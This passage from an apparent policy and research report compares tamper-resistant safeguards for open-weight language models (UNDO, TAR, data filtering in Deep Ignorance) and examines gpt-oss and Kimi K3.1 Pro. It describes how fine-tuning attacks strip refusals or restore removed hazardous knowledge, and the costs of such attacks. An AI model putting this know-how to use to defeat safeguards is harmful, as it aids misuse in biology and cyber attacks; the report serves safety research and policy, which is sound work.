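In practice, a developer has no teacher model that completely lacks the unwanted knowledge, so the team used a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Distillation from this teacher also worked, though the student's quality depends on the teacher's. In one arithmetic test, the team tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. An RMU teacher scored only 62 per cent on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 per cent for a teacher trained by another method, and distillation from the RMU teacher worked less well.

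Training a student from random weights is expensive. The team therefore developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model only partly and then repairs it by distillation. The starting weights of the student are

student = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The student is the unlearned model when α is 0, and a newly initialized model when α and β are both 1. A larger α removes more of the hidden knowledge but requires a longer repair. Resistance grew roughly in line with compute on the language task, but on arithmetic the improvement became meaningful only when α was at least 0.55.

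At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute that retraining required. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires a decision about every document.

The compute saving may be smaller than this, because Lee and colleagues compared training steps, not FLOPs. The teacher also has to process the text in each distillation step, which adds about a third to the computation unless its predictions are already stored. With batches of equal size, 60 to 80 per cent of the steps would then take 80 to 107 per cent of the FLOPs. UNDO's clearer advantage is that it needs so little labelled data.

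UNDO also reduced capability in the more realistic test, where the team used it to remove the knowledge that WMDP tests from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Relearning became harder, but the MMLU score was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between capability and resistance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they stopped the repair too early, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data. A longer repair might recover more of the lost capability, but this has not been shown for a large model, and UNDO's strongest results come from models with 100 million parameters.

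### A controlled test of filtering

*Deep Ignorance* tests the alternative of keeping hazardous material out of the pretraining data. Researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They kept the design and number of training tokens the same and changed only how they filtered the text. Differences between the models can therefore be attributed to filtering with more confidence than if the models came from different developers.

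The filter has two stages. The first searches for keywords taken from scientific papers on hazardous biology and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92 per cent of the pretraining text passes this stage, which takes very little compute. The second stage uses a small language model to classify the remaining documents and removes those that seem hazardous. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every document with two or more keywords. The researchers tried both versions in the main phase of pretraining, which used 500 billion tokens, and in a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional text.

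The table shows percentages of correct answers. The general average covers MMLU, HellaSwag and two other tests, one of physical common sense and one of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only | Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
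| Keywords only | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Keywords only | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

The researchers used altered versions of WMDP because models can exploit its multiple-choice format. Always choosing the longest option correctly answers 46 per cent of the original biology questions. When the options were hidden and the model had to rate each answer separately, filtering lowered the score to about the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

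Filtering lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 to 1.8 points. If the 1.7-point loss from the strictest filter came only from the four biology-related subjects out of 57, the model would have lost about 24 points in each, leaving it with almost no knowledge of biology. Part of the loss is therefore probably due to a slight general decline or to chance. Chance could matter, because one filtered model scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered one at predicting last words, and removing hazardous biology could hardly have caused that improvement.

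Filtering therefore seems to have reduced capability far less than TAR did. But the unfiltered model was already weak, at 44.9 per cent on MMLU. The researchers also did not train any of these models to hold conversations, so the tests can't reveal the kind of broken writing that MT-Bench detected in TAR models. The strictest filter removed more than 8 per cent of all documents, many of them harmless, and removing so much text could have effects that these benchmarks miss.

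### The price of filtering

The version of the filter that used the most compute took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.83 per cent of the 3.14 × 10²² used in pretraining. (This pretraining figure is higher than the rule of thumb gives, mainly because the researchers repeated some calculations to save memory.) Using the second stage only in the final phase reduced the overhead to 0.61 per cent. Filtering therefore took somewhat more compute than the estimate for TAR.

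Filtering should take a smaller percentage of pretraining compute for larger models. About 70 per cent of the filtering compute went into preparing the filter, which a developer would not have to repeat for a bigger model. The rest depends on the amount of text, while pretraining compute depends on both the amount of text and the number of parameters. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, the overhead would be about 0.08 per cent.

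These figures leave out the compute lost to mistakes. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover that a filter is faulty only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. A 5 per cent chance of this would add an expected 5 per cent to pretraining compute, six times what the filter itself uses. Testing the filter on small models first would reduce the risk, but larger models may learn more from a few stray documents, and it is unclear whether they need stricter filters.

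### Resistance and its limits

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related text, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened the safeguards in models that relied on rerouting.

Matching this with TAR could take a lot of compute. By the earlier calculation, simulating 10,000-step attacks in every outer step would take about a third of the compute needed to pretrain a *Deep Ignorance* model. TAR might not need attacks that long, since training on 64-step attacks often protected against 500-step attacks. But its resistance already varied from run to run at 1,000 steps, so the simulated attacks would probably need to be longer than 64 steps.

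The 300 million tokens are only about 0.06 per cent of the models' training data. The researchers accept that someone who can run such an attack could run a longer one at little extra cost. They think a shortage of high-quality hazardous text may be the greater obstacle for attackers, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. Adding rerouting to filtering stopped the models from using the passages, but no combination of safeguards held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given a passage.

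This weakness could help honest users. Fine-tuning a filtered model on virology reports may teach it little, since the model also learned little from hazardous papers, but a vaccine laboratory could include the relevant report in each request. The laboratory might lose that option too if the developer added rerouting to close the gap.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the safeguard by adding false information about hazardous biology to the final phase of training. This brought no convincing benefit and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing answers on a biology test.

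### Other evidence on filtering

Developers' own results are less consistent. Casper and colleagues report that filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in two 2025 studies, including *Deep Ignorance*, but that OpenAI found its filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. By August 2025, several companies had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but according to *Deep Ignorance*, none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they measured success. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether a poor result is due to a weak filter or a limit of filtering itself.

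Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering pretraining data works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for niche topics, which a model may be able to reconstruct from related material. They consider it an open question whether filtering can remove offensive hacking skills without also removing cyber defence skills.

Filtering is a poor substitute for refusal training. After safety training, models pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models pretrained on unfiltered data. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. Filtering can remove those facts, but a model can still pick up the tendency to comply from ordinary text.

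### When each approach is cheaper

The table compares the extra compute with the compute needed to pretrain a model of about 7 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The LAT and TAR figures are estimates.

| Approach | Extra compute, as a share of pretraining | When the developer can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| LAT | Below 0.05% | After pretraining |
| TAR, knowledge restriction | About 0.2% | After pretraining |
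| Filtering | 0.61–0.83% | Before pretraining |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 60–80%, counted in training steps | After pretraining |

Filtering is the best choice for a developer who is about to pretrain a model and wants to keep out a broad field of hazardous knowledge. It uses slightly more compute than TAR but appears to do much less damage to the model. However, the developer has to choose which subjects to filter before training begins. If a new hazard were discovered afterwards, filtering it out would require pretraining again, which takes more than 100 times as much compute as the filtering itself.

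For an existing model, LAT and rerouting can strengthen refusals against hostile prompts with little compute, but they offer little protection against fine-tuning. TAR can make the removal of knowledge last longer with a modest amount of compute, but it greatly reduces capability. UNDO may offer a better balance if its results hold for large models, but its strongest setting could add $60 million to $80 million for a model that cost $100 million to pretrain.

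UNDO is much more attractive when a developer already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one. Unlearning the hazardous material in the large model first adds little compute and makes the smaller model harder to tamper with. This only works if the developer publishes the smaller model and keeps the original private, because the hazardous knowledge could still be recovered from the original weights.

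## How developers of open-weight models have weighed the costs

Developers rarely discuss tamper-resistant training when they release a model, so there is little direct evidence that its costs have deterred them from using it. OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have explained their decisions in more detail than most. Both removed some hazardous material from their training data and considered whether their model would be more dangerous than models that were already available.

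### What developers report

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten popular families of language models. They chose the most downloaded model released in 2025 by each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. None of the ten reports mentions tamper-resistant training. The table shows how much they cover two other safeguards.

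| Developer and model | Choosing training data for safety | Testing the model after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | A paragraph | A separate study |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | A whole section | No mention |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | A paragraph | No mention |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron Nano | A paragraph | No mention |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Google, Gemma 3 | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
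| DeepSeek, LG, Z.AI and GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |

Some of the passages on training data concern safety training after pretraining, not the removal of hazardous text before pretraining that made the *Deep Ignorance* models hard to tamper with. None of the reports discusses tamper-resistant training, so none gives cost as a reason for leaving it out.

Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have also published separate filters that screen requests and answers. Developers may prefer filters because they reduce a model's usefulness so little, but filters are also much easier to build than tamper-resistant models. This preference is therefore weak evidence about how much tamper-resistant training reduces capability or usefulness.

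*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy paper from a Brussels think tank, criticises Meta for publishing the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. It reports that Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no wider tests of dangerous capabilities. Without such tests, outsiders can't judge how much harm a tamper-resistant safeguard might prevent, and so can't judge how much capability would be worth giving up for it.

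### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two main safeguards. OpenAI filtered hazardous text, especially on biosecurity, out of the pretraining data and then trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

OpenAI did not expect its models' refusals to survive fine-tuning by an attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned private copies of the larger model to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing could make it. Refusals of unsafe requests fell almost to zero, with no loss of general capability.

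The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It improved in biology but still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the company's own tests. It averaged about the same as o3 on four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit. Cybersecurity training made little difference. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

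OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. Its safety advisers concluded that the model stayed below the High level even after this fine-tuning, and at least one existing open-weight model scored almost as well on most of the biology tests. That comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the team did not fine-tune the other models in the same way.

By this reasoning, if the model isn't dangerous enough even after its refusals are removed, making them tamper-resistant would bring only a small benefit, and even a modest loss of capability might outweigh that benefit. OpenAI did not make this argument, and neither document gives lost capability or usefulness as a reason for not using tamper-resistant training.

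The company may need such training later. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open-weight models could reach the High level if progress continues. They write that safe releases would then probably require new approaches, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, and they cite TAR, self-destructing models and Booster as examples. They add that comparing each model only with existing ones is risky, because small increases in danger from a series of releases could add up to a large one.

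OpenAI got disappointing results from filtering. The company roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After the team trained both models to stop refusing, the models did about equally well on biology.

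This is weaker evidence against filtering than it seems. Halving a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove hazardous documents altogether. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous text and may also have used it for o4-mini, in which case the comparison would not show the filter's effect. The two models could also have differed in other ways. The reduction does not seem to have harmed gpt-oss, but it brought no clear safety benefit either.

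### What tamper resistance might have cost gpt-oss

The losses that researchers have measured in small models would matter commercially if they carried over to gpt-oss. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger gpt-oss model scores 90.0 on MMLU and the smaller one scores 85.3, a difference of 4.7 points. The milder version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by 4.8 points. A loss of that size would leave the larger gpt-oss model no better on this test than the smaller one, which has less than a fifth as many parameters.

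The damage could also affect uses that OpenAI wants to encourage. The company suggests that open models could be especially valuable in global health, where organisations may have little money or need to keep patients' data private. gpt-oss-120b scores 57.6 on HealthBench, a test built on realistic health conversations, compared with 42.5 for the smaller model. But the TAR biosecurity model that Qi and colleagues tested could no longer define an enzyme, so a similar safeguard could damage gpt-oss-120b most in health.

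OpenAI also describes the freedom to modify open models as one of their most useful properties. For example, it tells developers that they can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the hostile prompts they encounter. A safeguard that made fine-tuning harder could therefore also hinder developers trying to make the model safer.

Training compute is a less likely obstacle. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for any one token. The earlier estimate for TAR was 106 GPU-hours for a model that uses all 8 billion of its parameters. Adjusting for the difference gives

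106 × 5.1 ÷ 8 ≈ 68 GPU-hours

Even a thousand runs of that length would add only about 3 per cent to the original training. All 117 billion parameters would still have to fit in memory, which would take about 18 GPUs of the kind used for TAR, not counting activations, but OpenAI could easily supply them. The estimate assumes that TAR would work on a model of this design with the same settings, which nobody has shown. If TAR's drawbacks did discourage OpenAI, the main ones were probably lost capability and the staff time needed to make an unproven method work.

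### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material on cyberattacks from its training data because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Two government agencies tested Kimi K3, the model's predecessor, before Moonshot released its weights in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, as TechInformed reported in *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. Because refusals had achieved so little, removing the offensive cyber skills themselves was a sensible next step.

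To measure the filter's effect, Moonshot trained a similar version of the model without it. On a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of the problems and the released model solved 81.0 per cent.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33 per cent on the same test. The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next and would have risen by 57.5 without the filter, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement.

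The effect may be small partly because Moonshot intervened late. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company filtered the material used in mid-training, a phase that follows the main part of pretraining, and the tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Moonshot also chose to keep general programming skill, which is much of what a hacker needs.

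For the same reason, the filter may be easier to undo than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, whose models never saw most of the hazardous text. Moonshot's two scores describe the models before any tampering, so they can't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the lost skill. The licence permits fine-tuning, as Metro Libre reported in *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model's size is a more practical barrier, because its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes in their usual format, far more than a home computer can handle. The size obstructs honest users as much as attackers.

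### Whether the filter made Kimi less useful

Moonshot AI kept general programming material in the training data and promotes the model's "major advances in coding" in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published a table of test results in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A selection appears below, with two leading closed models and a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights.

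| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 94.2 | 93.9 | 96.1 | 92.2 |
| Coding (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 | 42.3 |
| Coding (DeepSWE) | 75.5 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| Coding (Program Bench) | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 29.1 |
| Hacking (ExploitBench) | 74.7 | 91.0 | 100 | not given |
| Hacking (ExploitGym) | 20.7 | 34.5 | 42.4 | not given |
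| Hacking (Moonshot's own test) | 81.0 | not given | not given | 85.7 |

Kimi matches the closed models in science and on two of the three coding tests but is well behind on the two public hacking tests. A narrow, successful filter would produce this pattern. However, Kimi is also far behind on the third coding test, Program Bench, so the filter may not explain all of the gap in hacking, or it may also have somewhat weakened Kimi's programming.

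The table has no general scores for the unfiltered version, so it can't show the filter's effect on general capability. In Agent Arena, which measures how well models perform real users' tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 5.1 per cent above the average model, up from 0.9 per cent for K3. But Moonshot also gave the new model much more training, which could hide a loss from the filter, just as Cygnet's extra training could hide a loss from rerouting. The results do rule out a collapse like the one independent testers found in TAR models.

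When safety training weakens a model's hacking ability, defenders also lose some useful capability. According to The Indian Express, Moonshot argues that open-weight models can improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A small hospital could use a closed model to check its booking system, but only if it can afford one and is allowed to send its code to another company.

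### Competition and shared benefits

Users who dislike a safeguard can choose another model. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025. Few are near the frontier, but even a handful of good alternatives would make it risky for a developer to give up several points of capability. They also note that some companies publish weights so that others will build on their models. A safeguard that interferes with fine-tuning would undermine that aim even if it left test scores unchanged.

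Making a model tamper-resistant would reduce capability only for that developer's users, while the public would share any benefit. Suppose there are ten equally capable open-weight models and one developer makes its model tamper-resistant. Its users lose capability immediately, but the public gains almost nothing because someone planning an attack can use any of the other nine. The safeguard becomes valuable only when most of the other developers adopt one too.

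Casper and colleagues accept that private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. They add that the work is risky for researchers, because every safeguard will fail against a sufficiently determined attacker. Özcan and colleagues similarly think methods such as TAR may go unused without better incentives and clearer norms for release.

The argument from competition is weaker for the most capable open-weight model. Attackers who want its extra ability have no equally good substitute, so a safeguard on it can help even if no other developer adopts one. The safeguard needs to protect only the abilities in which the model is ahead. On Moonshot's own hacking test, for example, an unfiltered Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored 4.8 points higher than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but the released version scored 4.7 points lower. If attackers could obtain the DeepSeek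 model just as easily, the filter removed the advantage Kimi would have offered them on this test, though it would have to survive tampering to keep that advantage from returning.

This benefit lasts only until a rival catches up. Even so, a developer that leads the field has more reason to accept a loss of capability, and can absorb it more easily, than one that is a year behind.

### Whether a delay is worth the loss

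Tamper resistance can at best make misuse slower and more expensive. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even on models that withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning. They are unsure whether a shortage of suitable training data would delay attackers longer.

Sceptics in biosecurity add that any protection will weaken with time. Removing a safeguard and training an unprotected model from scratch both become cheaper as computing prices fall and training methods improve. AI agents can also do more and more of the engineering. Suppose a developer wants the computing for an attack to cost at least $10,000 three years after release. If only hardware improves, at roughly the recent rate of 1.4 times a year, that computing must cost about $27,000 at release (10,000 × 1.4³). If better algorithms also cut the compute required to a third each year,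 it must cost about $740,000 (10,000 × 4.2³).

Algorithms may not keep improving at that rate, and the improvements may help attackers less with fine-tuning than with training from scratch. But current safeguards fall so far short of either figure that the sceptics' conclusion holds even if progress is much slower. The sceptics also argue that the people most able to build a biological weapon can pay for a laboratory, so a sum like $10,000 for computing wouldn't deter them.

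Larger models may be harder to tamper with because each fine-tuning step takes more compute. But they also tend to need fewer examples to learn, which would reduce the number of steps. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect. If the number of steps stayed the same, a safeguard that is almost useless on a 7-billion-parameter model could still be a serious obstacle on one the size of Kimi.

A delay can be worthwhile if others use the time. Software companies could fix the vulnerabilities that a new model can find, and governments could improve screening of synthetic DNA orders. The case is much stronger for a safeguard that lowers capability by half a point than for one that lowers it as much as TAR does.

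### Reasons to accept some cost

The costs measured so far may fall. Casper and colleagues suggest applying tamper-resistance methods for longer or during pretraining, and training against a wider variety of attacks. They also suggest studying models that have never learned a hazardous subject to design better training objectives. They think safer models can compete only if developers precisely balance removing harmful abilities with preserving useful ones. But they think training a finished model may never be able to remove some kinds of knowledge completely.

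*Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a short position paper, is more optimistic. It argues that refusals are worth strengthening even if attackers can eventually remove them, because methods such as TAR and ReFAT make them harder to remove. It also favours removing dangerous knowledge but accepts that this can damage useful abilities. Its optimism is based largely on results from the methods' inventors, and even those showed only a modest benefit from the refusal version of TAR. One reader of the paper objected that calling such methods promising might lead policymakers to assume the methods will be ready in time.

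A narrow safeguard could limit the loss of capability and usefulness while the research continues. Moonshot limited its filter to one subject and still produced a model that led the open-weight models in Agent Arena. Safeguards are harder to keep narrow in biology because hazardous knowledge overlaps so much with ordinary science.

The most persuasive reason to accept some loss of capability or usefulness is that a developer might otherwise not publish the weights at all. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers base how openly they release a model on how safe they can show it to be. Ordinary models could remain fully open, while the most dangerous would be available only to approved researchers or in controlled environments. They acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any kind of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

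If a developer would otherwise withhold a model, the protected version should be compared with no release rather than with an unprotected release. For example, a clinic that must keep its data on its own machines might be using an older open model that answers 70 per cent of its questions correctly, when a newer model could answer 85 per cent. If a safeguard lowered the newer model's score to 78 per cent, the clinic would lose 7 percentage points compared with an unprotected release but gain 8 compared with no release. This argument works only if the safeguard is strong enough to change the developer's decision. A developer that considers a model too dangerous to publish should not change its mind because of a safeguard that an attacker can remove for a few hundred dollars.

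### Laws and official guidance

A legal requirement for tamper-resistant training could solve the problem of competition by imposing its drawbacks on every developer. But Özcan and colleagues reported no specific requirement for it in their July 2025 review of the rules in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, advises developers to adopt technical safety measures before release. Since developers can't easily monitor an open model afterwards, the code encourages them to focus on documentation, warning downstream users about risks, and safeguards they can apply beforehand. Tamper-resistant training would fit this advice, but so would filtering the training data.

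The other three governments asked for less. The United States had a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and no binding rules for open weights. The United Kingdom had an institute that tested advanced models but no law aimed at open ones. China's 2023 rules for generative AI mainly covered content, intellectual property and users' rights.

In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities, The Indian Express reports. If the final rules treat published weights as an export, Chinese developers would have a legal reason to remove hacking skills from their open models, though the rules might not require the removal to last.

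A rule requiring tamper resistance would have to specify which attacks a model must withstand and the attacker's budget. It would also need a reliable test. If the standard were too low, developers could meet it with a safeguard that reduces capability and stops almost no one. No defence in TamperBench withstood the full range of tampering, and a standard beyond the reach of any current method would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of capable models. Such a ban would work only if it applied in most countries with leading developers, because users anywhere can download a model published in any one of them.
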